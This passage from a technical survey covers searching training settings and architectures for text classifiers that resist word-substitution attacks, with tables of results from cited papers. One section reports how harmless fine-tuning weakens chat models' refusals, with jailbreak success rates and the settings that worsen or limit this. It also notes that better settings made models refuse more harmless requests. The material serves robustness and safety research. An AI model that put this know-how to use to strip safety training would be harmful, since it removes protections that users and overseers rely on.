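| Label smoothing | 0.1 to 0.5 | 11.64% | 9.22% | 45.58% | 59.77% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 0.1 to 0.5 | 23.50% | 10.61% | 44.17% | 59.77% |
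| High temperature | 10 | 45.63% | 46.38% | 51.27% | 59.21% |

The choice of defense matters much more on some tasks than on others. High-temperature training added about 40 points on film reviews and paraphrases, 8 on science statements and 1 on social situations. The model for social situations had only 13 points to regain because its clean accuracy was 71.24%. The model for science statements had 51 points to regain, so its small gain has some other cause.

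The comparison is uneven because Wang and Lin tuned only the two forms of label smoothing and ran adversarial training at its default settings. PGD adversarial training might do better at another strength. Overconfidence may also have inflated the high-temperature scores. Label smoothing changes a model's confidence too, so its gains need the same recalibration test.

Wang and Lin also varied the training temperature between 1 and 20, using a version of the method that adjusts the temperature for each example. Higher temperatures generally helped, but 20 was slightly worse than 10 on film reviews. The adjustment adds half the entropy of the model's prediction to the temperature, which raises a temperature of 10 by at most 5% when there are two classes. Even so, this version did better than the fixed temperature under TextFooler in all 12 combinations of model and two-class dataset, by up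 to 4 points. The adjustment seems too small to explain this difference, and repeating the runs with new seeds would show how much of it is chance.

Stronger adversarial training helps some text models. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes adversarial training for the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The model's accuracy on attacked text rose steadily as the researchers raised the strength of the training attack through six values from 1 to 50. At the highest value, accuracy on clean images fell to 65.5%, from 74.7% for the starting model. Limiting the training attack to changes that preserved the text's meaning reduced this loss. The best value for text was the largest one tested, so a larger one might have done better.

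### Model size and adaptation

A model's size and earlier training also affect its robustness. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues trained ten models, with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters, to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. Each model learned its task from 600 examples, either directly or after first training on 12,000 examples of a related task.

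The extra stage usually made the models easier to attack, even when it improved clean accuracy. For the smallest GPT-2 model on gender bias, clean accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, but the attack success rate, averaged over TextFooler and a gradient-based attack, rose from 39.7% to 47.8%. The attack success rate tended to rise less for larger models. Across the three tasks, it rose by an average of 14% of its original value for BERT and 3% for BERT-large. Exceptions included RoBERTa-large on political bias, where the rate rose by a third, from 35.5% to 47.4%.

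Turbal and colleagues used LoRA for the three largest models and full fine-tuning for the other seven. Without the extra stage, average attack success rates were between 49% and 56% for the LoRA models and between 40% and 50% for the others. LoRA may not be the reason for the difference, because they trained no model both ways and the learning rate varied 80-fold between models. A search that compares LoRA with full fine-tuning should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each.

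Adversarial training had mixed effects on BERT when adversarial examples made up 10% of the training data. After BERT had trained on all three tasks in turn, the attack success rate for gender bias was 26.4%, compared with 33.1% without the adversarial examples. For hate speech, the first task in the sequence, the rate was higher with them (25.3% compared with 21.6%). A defense that helps on one task may need a different strength on another.

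### Fine-tuning chat models on harmless data

The most detailed study for chat models is *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, in which Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage that harmless fine-tuning can do to a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers from the Dolly dataset, then sent it 520 harmful requests.

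With settings from earlier work, including a learning rate of 0.00002, the model gave unsafe answers to 15.96% of the requests (83). With the best settings found, it gave unsafe answers to 4.62% (24). Its score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so the safer model hadn't simply learned less. On Alpaca, another harmless dataset, better settings reduced the unsafe share from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the score for following instructions fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

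Kim and colleagues varied the settings by hand and did not use Bayesian optimization. For the Dolly runs, they tried:

- **Learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005.** At the highest rate, the unsafe share stayed high however long they trained. At a lower rate, training for more epochs reduced it from 15.56% to 8.56%.
- **Batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256.** Larger batches were safer.
- **Gradient accumulation over 1, 5, 10 and 20 batches.** This adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, and more accumulation was safer.

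Batch size and gradient accumulation have largely the same effect. Accumulating ten batches of 8 makes each update depend on 80 examples, much as a batch size of 80 would. Increasing either also reduces the number of updates per epoch. With 14,400 examples, an epoch takes 900 updates at a batch size of 16 but about 56 at 256. Kim and colleagues compensated by training for more epochs.

They explain the results by how far training moves the weights. Models that ended up farther from the original weights gave more unsafe answers. In a test without fine-tuning, they added random noise to the original weights, and the model lost its safeguards at a noise level that only slightly reduced its usefulness. Large, frequent updates may therefore remove refusals long before they harm the model's other abilities.

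The experimenters appear to have chosen the best settings using the same 520 requests, which favors settings that did well by chance. But the standard error of the difference is only about 2 points, so sampling error can't explain an 11-point drop.

#### What keyword matching misses

The headline figures come from keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a fixed list that includes "illegal", "Sorry" and "Hello!". An answer that explains how to commit a crime and adds that doing so is illegal would therefore count as safe. Keyword matching can also count a safe answer as unsafe. One of the paper's examples of a safe reply tells the user not to spread fake news but contains none of the listed phrases.

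Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The average fell from 1.594 to 1.338 with the better settings, which supports the direction of the result but not the exact percentages.

Results on other prompts are less favorable. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B and two smaller chat models after fine-tuning on Dolly. It includes a weight-averaging method that Kim and colleagues propose.

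| Model and training | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Jailbreak success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, default settings | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48% |
| Llama-2-7B, best settings | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76% |
| Llama-2-7B, averaging | 2.50% | 37.25% | 80.00% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default settings | 63.46% | 83.10% | 88.57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, best settings | 13.27% | 66.70% | 80.00% |
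| Qwen2.5-3B, averaging | 3.08% | 70.55% | 87.62% |
| Phi-3-3B, default settings | 49.04% | 79.95% | 82.86% |
| Phi-3-3B, best settings | 18.27% | 65.65% | 77.62% |
| Phi-3-3B, averaging | 1.54% | 49.35% | 78.57% |

Better settings sharply reduced unsafe answers to plain requests, but about half or more of the jailbreaks still worked. The share of harmless requests that the models answered also fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, so part of the improvement came from refusing more often. A search over these settings would need a second objective that measures how often the model answers harmless requests.

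#### Averaging the weights

The averaging method keeps a running average of the weights during training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after update $t$, and $\eta$ controls how much of the previous average remains. The average starts from the original weights and is meant to keep the model near them. On Dolly, Kim and colleagues report 2.70% unsafe answers (14 of the 520) in their main comparison, with a score of 4.33 for following instructions. The best settings gave 24 unsafe answers, and the difference could be due to chance.

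The formula doesn't fully explain the result. Kim and colleagues give $\eta$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Even at 0.25, the original weights would make up only $0.25^5$, about 0.1%, of the average after five updates, so the averaged model would be almost identical to the ordinary fine-tuned one and about as unsafe. The results would make more sense if every update mixed some of the original weights back in. Checking the code before adding $\eta$ to a search would show whether it does this.

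### Does a lower learning rate make a model safer?

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, also found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate, then leveled off above about 0.00005. They suggest a lower rate as a simple precaution.

A later study found no learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0002 that produced a net gain in safety. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three open chat models safer by using LoRA to train them on the replies of a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. On 3,150 other prompts, Gemma-2-2B's attack success rate rose from 5.0% to an average of 19.7% over five training runs, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.6%. The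 rate for Llama-3-8B hardly changed. Training all the weights of Gemma-2-2B instead of using LoRA gave a similarly bad result.

These findings can be reconciled because the studies used different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared good settings with poor ones, while Zhang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the originals. As the learning rate approaches zero, fine-tuning changes the model less, and its attack success rate approaches that of the original. A lower learning rate can therefore limit the damage without making the model safer than the original.

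The training data also differed. About a third of o1-mini's replies were what Zhang and colleagues call boundary cases, which are technically safe but discuss the dangerous topic at length. When they trained only on simple refusals, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate fell from its original 12.5% to 5.9%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 5.7% to 4.0%. No learning rate had lowered attack success below its original level. Gemma-2-2B's rate still rose, but only to 12.0%. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 15,000 examples from Orca, a third harmless dataset, and got no unsafe answers.

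However, choosing data carefully doesn't always prevent the damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports fine-tuning chat models on just 100 harmless examples. One model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 83.0%. When researchers avoided the examples that conflicted most with its safety training, the rate still rose to 54.2%.

Scoring may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' judge had a separate category for incoherent or irrelevant replies, and in three of four runs Llama-3-8B gave more of these after training. Keyword matching would usually count such replies as unsafe because they contain no refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes results that vary widely with the model, the LoRA settings, the data and the safety scoring method. A learning rate that was safe in one study is therefore only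 a starting point for another model. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary the learning rate and the data together on the same model, with the same judge.

### A search space for a text classifier

The following search space would suit a classifier the size of BERT or RoBERTa that must withstand word substitutions. The ranges extend somewhat beyond published values because researchers mostly chose those for clean accuracy.

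| Setting | Range | Scale | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000005 to 0.0001 | logarithmic | always |
| Examples per update | 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 | doubling steps | always |
| Epochs | 2 to 8 | whole numbers | always |
| Label smoothing | 0 to 0.5 | linear | always |
| Training temperature | 1 to 20 | logarithmic | always |
| Adversarial training | none, perturbed embeddings, finished adversarial examples | categories | always |
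| Share of examples attacked | 0.1 to 1 | linear | with either kind of adversarial training |
| Largest change to an embedding | 0.05 to 2 | logarithmic | with perturbed embeddings |
| Attack steps | 1 to 10 | whole numbers | with perturbed embeddings |

Sampling a setting on a logarithmic scale gives each doubling of its value the same probability. In this range, 46% of learning rates drawn at random on a logarithmic scale would fall below 0.00002, a common choice for BERT, compared with only 16% on a linear scale. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues also draw learning rates on a logarithmic scale, and they treat the LoRA rank as a choice among 8, 16, 32 and 64.

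The search range should include both low and high learning rates. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports that in image models, lower rates helped against adversarial examples made on another model but hurt against attacks that query the model directly.

The search space has a single setting for examples per update, which covers both batch size and gradient accumulation and interacts strongly with the number of epochs. With 6,920 training sentences, the size of the film-review set in Wang and Lin's benchmark, two epochs give 1,730 updates at 8 examples each but only 108 at 128. A configuration with large batches and few epochs may score badly just because the model has barely trained, so TPE needs joint densities over these two settings.

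The step size of the training attack isn't in the table because it depends on two other settings. Wang and Lin's defaults were five steps of 0.03, a starting offset of 0.05 and a maximum change of 1. If each step is 0.03 long, the attack can move an embedding by at most 0.20, so it can never reach the limit of 1 and tuning that limit would have no effect. A simple fix is to set the step size to 1.5 times the maximum change divided by the number of steps, so the attack can always reach its limit.

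The table also leaves out the test-time temperature, for the reason given earlier, and each trial should recalibrate the model before attacking it. The table could include a second learning rate, because *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* treats standard and adversarial training as phases that need separate settings.

A trial without adversarial training uses six of the nine settings, and one with perturbed embeddings uses all nine. Nine settings are a lot to search in a few dozen trials. With a budget of 30 trials, an engineer could fix the number of epochs at four and the attack steps at five, and start the search from the usual defaults instead of only from random configurations. If the best result lies at the edge of a range, as it did for CLIP, the engineer should extend that range before the final trials.

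A larger classifier trained with LoRA should have higher learning rates. Zhang and colleagues used 0.0002 with LoRA and 0.00002 when they trained all the weights, so multiplying the learning-rate range by ten is a reasonable first guess. The adapter's rank would then be a tenth setting.

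## Searching over architectures

An architecture search varies the type, number and width of a network's layers and how they connect. Most published searches aim for accuracy or small size. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RoSearch*, also scored text classifiers on how well they withstood attack, but they used evolutionary search instead of Bayesian optimization.

### What can vary in a text model

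BERT and most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer first applies self-attention, which lets each word use information from every other word in the text. Several units called heads do this in parallel. A feed-forward network then processes each word separately. The simplest search varies the number of layers, the number of heads and the width, which is how many numbers represent each word. TPE can search these like any other numerical settings.

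A wider search also replaces some of the self-attention with other operations, such as convolution, which combines each word only with its neighbors in a short window. *FlexiBERT* (Tuli, Dedhia and colleagues, 2022) allowed only two or four layers but let each layer have its own type, width and feed-forward size. These choices give about 3.32 billion different networks.

Guo and colleagues built their networks by repeating one block several times. Each block has an input, an output and up to four layers between them, and the search can link these nodes in any pattern that runs forward from input to output.

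| Choice | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Repeats of the block | 3 to 8 |
| Width between blocks | 128, 256, 512 |
| Type of each layer | convolution (window of 1, 3 or 5 words), separable convolution (3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 words), self-attention (4, 8 or 16 heads), gated linear unit |
| Output width of each layer | 128, 256, 512 |
| How a node combines several inputs | add, multiply, concatenate |
| Activation function of a node | none, ReLU, Swish |
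| Links between the six nodes | any subset of 15 |

A separable convolution has fewer weights than a standard one, and a gated linear unit uses one part of its output to scale another. Multiplying the numbers of options gives about 58 quadrillion combinations, although many are invalid or describe the same network as another combination.

BERT owes much of its accuracy to pretraining on large amounts of text. Its pretrained weights fit only its own architecture, so a search that changes the architecture, unlike one that changes the learning rate, cannot simply reuse them. Tuli and colleagues copied weights from a similar network they had already trained if at least 80% of the layers matched, counting from the input. Otherwise they pretrained the new network. Guo and colleagues used distillation, which trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher.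 The student can have any architecture.

### Describing an architecture to the surrogate

A Gaussian process has no obvious way to measure the distance between two diagrams of linked layers. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) calls a compact description of a network an encoding. The most common encoding for such diagrams is a list of the layers plus an adjacency matrix, a grid of ones and zeros that records which layer feeds into which.

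*A Study on Encodings for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) points out that the order of the nodes in this matrix is arbitrary. If a block has a convolution and a self-attention layer side by side, the matrix depends on which one is listed first. A surrogate that compares the two possible matrices would treat the same network as two different ones.

A path encoding avoids this by recording every route from input to output. *BANANAS* (2019), a search method for image models, introduced it. However, different networks can share an encoding. For example, one self-attention layer that feeds both a convolution and a gated linear unit produces the same two routes as two self-attention layers, one feeding the convolution and the other feeding the gated linear unit. The encoding also grows quickly. The 12 layer options in the table above allow more than 22,000 routes of up to four layers, so *BANANAS*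 keeps only some of them.

Another approach defines the kernel directly on the network's graph. The Gaussian process formulas given earlier use only kernel values, so nothing else in them has to change. Ru, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Neural Architecture Search via Bayesian Optimisation with Weisfeiler-Lehman Kernels*, did this for image models with a kernel that counts shared patterns of increasing size. With a dot product as the basic comparison, it is

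$$k_{\text{WL}}(G,G') = \sum_{h=0}^{H} \phi_h(G)\cdot\phi_h(G')$$

The vector $\phi_0(G)$ counts how often each type of node appears in network $G$. The vector $\phi_1(G)$ counts each type of node together with its immediate neighbors, and each further step takes in a larger neighborhood. Ru and colleagues found that $H$ rarely needs to exceed 3 for blocks of this kind.

Suppose blocks A and B have the same layers in a different order. Block A runs from the input through self-attention and then convolution to the output, and block B has the convolution first. At $h=0$, both blocks contain one of each node, so the dot product is 4, the same as for two identical blocks. If the kernel labels each node at $h=1$ with whatever feeds it, block A has "self-attention fed by the input" and block B has "self-attention fed by convolution". Only the input node still matches, which adds 1. The total is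 5, compared with 8 for two identical blocks, so the surrogate treats A and B as related but different.

Tuli and colleagues object that this kernel checks only whether labels match. A self-attention layer of width 128 is more like one of width 256 than like a feed-forward layer, but the kernel counts both pairs as mismatches. They instead measured similarity by how much editing it takes to turn one network into another, counting a swap between very different components as a larger edit. They then trained an embedding that gives each network 16 coordinates, so that the distance between two networks approximates the amount of editing.

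To test this, Tuli and colleagues restricted the search to 9,312 networks and ran each of several search methods 50 times. They scored networks by their average result on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, with no attacks. Using the new coordinates instead of a plain list of features improved the methods' scores by 9% on average. Their own method, which uses neural networks as the surrogate, beat evolutionary search, random search and Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process.

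Even with a good surrogate, the optimizer must still find the network with the highest acquisition value. It can follow a slope to the peak when tuning a learning rate, but not when choosing an architecture, because architectures are discrete graphs. Ru and colleagues either drew candidate networks at random or made small changes to the best ones so far, then trained those that the acquisition function rated highest. The second method is a form of evolutionary search, except that Bayesian optimization ranks many altered copies with the surrogate and trains only a few, while ordinary evolutionary search trains them all.

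Sampling candidates can miss the best one. In *Global optimization of graph acquisition functions for neural architecture search*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote the rules for a valid network, the kernel and the acquisition function as one set of constraints, so that a standard solver can find a guaranteed optimum of the acquisition function. They tested the method on image models built from small blocks. One type of block has seven nodes and at most nine links. A block in Guo and colleagues' search space has only six nodes, but each layer has far more options.

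### An evolutionary search for robust small models

Guo and colleagues say they chose evolution because it is simple and had worked well in earlier architecture searches, and because it treats each network as an independent individual, which makes the results easier to analyze. They did not compare it with Bayesian optimization or random search.

They began by showing that distilled models are easy to attack. BERT scored 92.3% on clean sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 12.4% under TextFooler. A student called AdaBERT, whose architecture came from a search for accuracy and small size, scored 89.0% and 7.1%. Using an adversarially trained BERT as the teacher raised the student's adversarial accuracy only to 7.3%, and adding adversarial examples to the distillation data raised it to 7.9%. Since a robust teacher didn't produce a robust student, Guo and colleagues tried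 changing the student's architecture:

1. Start with the simplest architecture in the search space and make random changes to it, to create a population of 100.
2. Distill BERT into each architecture, attack the resulting student with TextFooler and calculate its fitness.
3. Draw two members of the population at random. Remove the one with lower fitness and make an altered copy of the other.
4. Distill, attack and score the copy, add it to the population and return to step 3 until fitness stops rising.

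An alteration changes the number of repeats, the width between blocks, one link, or one property of one node. The fitness of a student is a weighted sum, which has the weaknesses described earlier:

$$F = a_{\text{clean}} + a_{\text{adv}} - 2P$$

Both accuracies are percentages, and $P$ is the number of parameters in millions. Each extra million parameters must therefore add at least two points of clean and adversarial accuracy combined.

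The table compares the chosen students with BERT and with two other distilled models. PKD is a smaller model with the same kind of layers as BERT. AG News is a set of news articles in four categories.

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 clean | SST-2 under TextFooler | AG News clean | AG News under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110M | 92.3% | 12.4% | 95.0% | 27.0% |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 110M | 92.1% | 21.3% | 94.0% | 35.8% |
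| PKD | 67M | 90.7% | 6.2% | 94.8% | 18.7% |
| PKD, adversarially trained | 67M | 83.7% | 14.0% | 90.0% | 19.3% |
| AdaBERT | 6.4M | 89.0% | 7.1% | – | – |
| AdaBERT, adversarially trained | 6.4M | 73.4% | 22.0% | – | – |
| Students found by the search | 24M; 16.9M | 84.1% | 45.8% | 90.3% | 47.8% |

On SST-2, TextFooler overturned 87% of BERT's correct answers but only 46% of the student's. On AG News, the figures were 72% and 47%. The students lost 8.2 points of clean accuracy on SST-2 and 4.7 on AG News. Adversarial training lowered the other small models' clean accuracy by about as much or more, and improved their robustness far less.

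The fitness formula doesn't explain why the search chose the SST-2 student. The student has 24 million parameters, so its fitness is 84.1 + 45.8 − 48, or 81.9. AdaBERT is so small that it would score 83.3 without adversarial training and 82.6 with it. Guo and colleagues mention that students with similar fitness differed in accuracy and robustness, so they may have picked the most robust of several that nearly tied. The search may also have missed a better small network. Anyone who repeats the search should check that the size penalty matches the user's priorities, since two points per million parameters can cancel a gain of nearly 39 points in adversarial accuracy.

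### How far to trust the gain

The final test used TextFooler, the same attack that had guided the search. Guo and colleagues attacked every candidate directly because they saw no correlation between robustness to direct attacks and robustness to examples made against another model. That was sensible for the search, but it means the 45.8% shows only how well the student resists the attack used to select it.

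The paper also describes only a training set and a test set for each task, so the search probably scored its candidates on the same sentences used in the final comparison. If so, some of the gain is luck, because the student was picked as the best of at least 100 networks, while the rival models were not selected this way. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 30 points over BERT on SST-2.

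Overconfidence is a more serious possibility. Some architectures may produce extreme logits, for instance by multiplying several inputs together. Distillation should limit this, since part of the training loss pulls the student's logits towards BERT's. Recalibrating the student before the attack would show whether overconfidence is the explanation, but Guo and colleagues do not report doing so.

The comparison also lacks a group of random architectures of similar size, distilled in the same way, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the architecture and how much from the way Guo and colleagues trained their student models. There is some evidence that the architecture contributed, because adversarial accuracy rose gradually as the population evolved during the search, while clean accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%.

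### Patterns in the robust students

Guo and colleagues looked for features that the more robust SST-2 students had in common:

- **Self-attention:** A moderate number of these layers went with higher adversarial accuracy, but more of them went with lower clean accuracy.
- **Ordinary convolution and gated linear units:** More of these layers went with higher clean accuracy but lower adversarial accuracy.
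- **Separable convolution:** A moderate number went with higher accuracy of both kinds.
- **Size and links of the block:** Blocks with more than three connected layers were clearly more robust. Robustness rose once a block had four links and declined beyond eight.

Two layer types improved robustness, but too many layers of either type reduced the benefit. Separable convolution looks the most useful because it is the only layer type that did not raise one kind of accuracy while lowering the other.

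These are correlations, and they are hard to interpret because the students are not independent samples. Evolution makes each new student by altering a copy of an earlier one. If a robust ancestor happened to have two self-attention layers, many of its descendants would too, even if the layers did nothing for robustness. Changing one layer type at a time in a fixed block would be a better test. Guo and colleagues also analyzed only SST-2, so the patterns may not hold for news articles.

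A Gaussian process with Ru and colleagues' kernel uses counts of recognizable patterns in an architecture as its features, so one can calculate how the predicted score changes when the count of one pattern rises and the others stay fixed. Ru and colleagues averaged this effect over all the networks they had trained and divided it by its spread, so that unreliable estimates counted for less. In one set of image models, nearly every helpful pattern contained a convolution over a 3-by-3 patch of pixels. One could use the same calculation, with adversarial accuracy as the score, to find patterns worth testing one at a time in a text model.

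### Finding an accurate architecture and hardening it afterwards

Searching for a robust architecture takes a lot of compute because every candidate has to be tested against an attack. Rawat, Sinn and Buesser (2021), in *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step*, used an evolutionary search without attacks to find an accurate architecture, then adversarially trained only that one.

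An already trained network often collapsed when they suddenly switched it to adversarial training, so they introduced the attacks gradually. For text, training went through four stages in which the largest change to an embedding was 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Within each stage of $T$ updates, they lowered the learning rate and raised the number of attacked examples together. With $M$ examples in a batch, the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of attacked examples $K$ at update $t$ are

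$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right), \qquad \eta = \eta_{\text{init}}\,\gamma, \qquad K = \left\lfloor \tfrac{1}{2}\,M\,(1-\gamma) \right\rfloor$$

A batch of 32 therefore has no attacked examples at the start of a stage, 8 halfway through and 16 at the end. The attack was PGD with 30 steps and a step size proportional to the largest change allowed.

Rawat and colleagues tested the procedure on nine text tasks. The text models started from GloVe embeddings, an older set of fixed word vectors. The test attack was also PGD on the embeddings, limited to changes of at most 0.2. Before hardening, it reduced accuracy to 1.89% on CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, and to zero on the other eight tasks.

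| Task | Clean, before hardening | Clean, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 70.52% | 70.40% | 70.46% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 56.54% | 41.82% | 11.08% |
| Stanford (inference between sentences) | 60.17% | 63.04% | 49.57% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 82.66% | 74.55% | 26.51% |
| SMS spam | 98.54% | 98.66% | 86.38% |
| SNIPS (voice commands) | 98.43% | 98.43% | 57.81% |
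| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 59.31% | 63.52% | 50.89% |
| TREC (types of question) | 85.20% | 84.68% | 12.70% |
| YouTube (spam comments) | 93.05% | 94.09% | 44.79% |

Hardening lowered clean accuracy by 14.7 points on Yelp and 8.1 on IMDB, but on the other seven tasks clean accuracy fell only slightly or rose. After hardening, accuracy under attack ranged from 11% on Yelp to 86% on SMS spam.

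The CoLA result is suspicious because an attack designed to raise the loss shouldn't leave accuracy 0.06 points higher than on clean text. The most likely explanation is that the hardened model labels nearly every sentence grammatical. About 70% of the sentences in CoLA are grammatical, so such a model would score about 70% regardless of the attack. Results for each class would settle the question, but Rawat and colleagues don't report them. Tuli and colleagues scored CoLA with the Matthews correlation, which is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, and BERT-Mini, a small version of BERT, scored zero.

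The SMS result needs a similar check. About 87% of the messages in that collection are legitimate, so a filter that still passed all of them but also passed every attacked spam message would also score about 87%. The model's clean accuracy of 98.66% shows that it recognizes spam when there is no attack, but its score under attack doesn't show whether it still catches any. Either model would score well in a search. Averaging the accuracy on each class would reveal both failures, because a model that always gives the same answer on a two-class task would then score only 50%.

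These scores are not comparable to Guo and colleagues' results, because TextFooler replaces whole words, which may move an embedding much farther than 0.2. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, PGD training barely helped against TextFooler. Rawat and colleagues did not test their models against word substitutions.

Rawat and colleagues compared hardening with a search for robustness on only one dataset, the small photographs of CIFAR-10. An evolutionary search that included robustness took about 14 days and found a network with 93.2% accuracy on clean images and 46.3% under attack. Searching for accuracy and then hardening took about 2 days and gave 82.8% and 46.4%. They emphasize the nearly equal robustness, but the longer search also gave clean accuracy 10.4 points higher. For a user who cares about both, the shorter procedure is a quick starting point but doesn't replace the longer search.

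A natural next step would be to search for architectures that are robust after distillation, adversarially train the best few, and compare them with adversarially trained versions of the most accurate architectures. This would show whether a robust architecture still has an advantage when both models have had adversarial training.

### Does architecture matter much?

Some later work on images seems to suggest that architecture matters little for robustness. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* mentions earlier findings that it has only a minimal effect, and cites *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024), but the experiment in that paper addressed a narrower question.

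Andreina and colleagues combined three, five or seven image classifiers by averaging their predicted probabilities. In some groups every member had the same architecture, and in others each member's architecture was drawn at random. The attacker could not use the group, so it made adversarial examples on other models. On CIFAR-10, mixing architectures raised accuracy under attack by an estimated 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.9. Mixing architectures therefore adds little to a group of models. The experiment did not compare one architecture with another, as a search would, and did not include text or attacks made directly on the model.

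In the same analysis, tuning each member's learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately accounted for a gain of 34.5 points. This seems to favor searching over training settings rather than architectures, though some of the gain may have come from the data, since the separately tuned members trained on different parts of the dataset while members of the ordinary groups all trained on the whole dataset. On a second dataset, of clothing images, robustness was already about 94% and tuning made no clear difference.

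For text, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroLM*, provide some evidence that the best architecture for accuracy may be a poor choice under attack. ZeroLM is a recent method for ranking transformers without training them or running any data through them. For a weight matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, it averages the squares of the singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions:

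$$S = \frac{1}{\min(n,m)}\sum_{j=1}^{\min(n,m)} \sigma_j^2$$

It then adds up the scores of the self-attention and feed-forward parts, multiplying each by a different coefficient. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared weights. If every weight is initialized randomly with variance $s^2$, the expected score is $s^2\max(n,m)$, so for an untrained network the score largely reflects layer size. Across 500 networks from a space like Tuli and colleagues', the score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with GLUE scores, compared with 0.65 for the number of parameters.

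Chen and colleagues designed the ZeroLM score to predict ordinary performance, not robustness. When they searched for smaller versions of the chat-sized model LLaMA-7B, their two objectives were this score and the amount of computation. To check how the score relates to robustness, they cut 1,000 smaller networks out of BERT and tested them on adversarial sentences made against the full BERT. The table gives the rank correlation between the score and each kind of accuracy. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

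| Accuracy measured on | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.90 | about 0.6 |
| Adversarial examples from PWWS | −0.74 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial examples from TextBugger | −0.53 | −0.37 |
| Adversarial examples from TextFooler | 0.45 | 0.36 |

On SST-2, the networks that ZeroLM ranks highest did best on clean text and tended to do worst on the PWWS and TextBugger examples. Larger networks show almost the same pattern, with correlations between parameter count and accuracy of −0.74 on PWWS and −0.52 on TextBugger. They may resemble the full BERT more closely and so repeat its mistakes on sentences designed to fool it, but that doesn't explain why larger networks did better on TextFooler. Attacking each of the 1,000 networks directly might also give a different ranking.

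An engineer who uses such a score to discard weak candidates before training might therefore throw out some of the more robust ones. A safer method is to train and attack a few dozen architectures across the size range first, and use the score as a filter only if it predicts their adversarial accuracy.

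## What the search costs and how to make it cheaper

Each trial in a robustness search has two costs, training the model and attacking it. For $T$ trials of configurations $x_1$ to $x_T$, the total is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_{\text{train}}(x_t) + C_{\text{attack}}(x_t)\right), \qquad C_{\text{attack}} = n\,q\,c$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts attacked, $q$ is the average number of queries per text, and $c$ is the cost of one query. If all trials cost about the same, the total cost is the number of trials times the sum of the two costs.

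Guo and colleagues report that TextFooler needed an average of 169 queries per text to attack BERT on short film-review sentences. A search with 40 trials and 500 test sentences would therefore send 40 × 500 × 169, or 3.38 million, queries to the models, not counting training. With long film reviews, at 1,134 queries each, the total would be 22.7 million.

Whether training or attacking takes more compute depends on the defense. Training for four epochs on 6,920 sentences processes 27,680 examples. A training pass takes roughly three times as much compute as a query because it also runs backwards through the network, so the training is equivalent to about 83,000 queries, almost the same as the 84,500 in one trial's attack. Adversarial training with five PGD steps needs six such passes per example. This raises training to the equivalent of about 498,000 queries, or 85% of the trial's compute,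 so using a less compute-intensive test attack would save little.

The search also slows down as it finds more robust models, because TextFooler tries more words before it succeeds or gives up. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defenses for BERT against word substitution. On long film reviews, undefended BERT had an adversarial accuracy of 10.3%, and the attack took 488 queries per text. With the best defense, a stronger version of FreeLB called FreeLB++, adversarial accuracy rose to 45.3% and the attack took 1,026 queries per text.

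Some defenses multiply the computation again by averaging the model's output over many altered copies of each text. The benchmark used 100 copies of each news article. Attacking one such defense, SAFER, took 350 queries per article, or 35,000 passes through the network. A single trial that attacked 500 articles would take 17.5 million passes, five times as many as the whole 40-trial search above.

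Image models and chat models can take far more compute per trial. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* reports that adversarially training one image model can take up to 40 GPU hours, so 40 trials could take 1,600.

### An exhaustive search on image models

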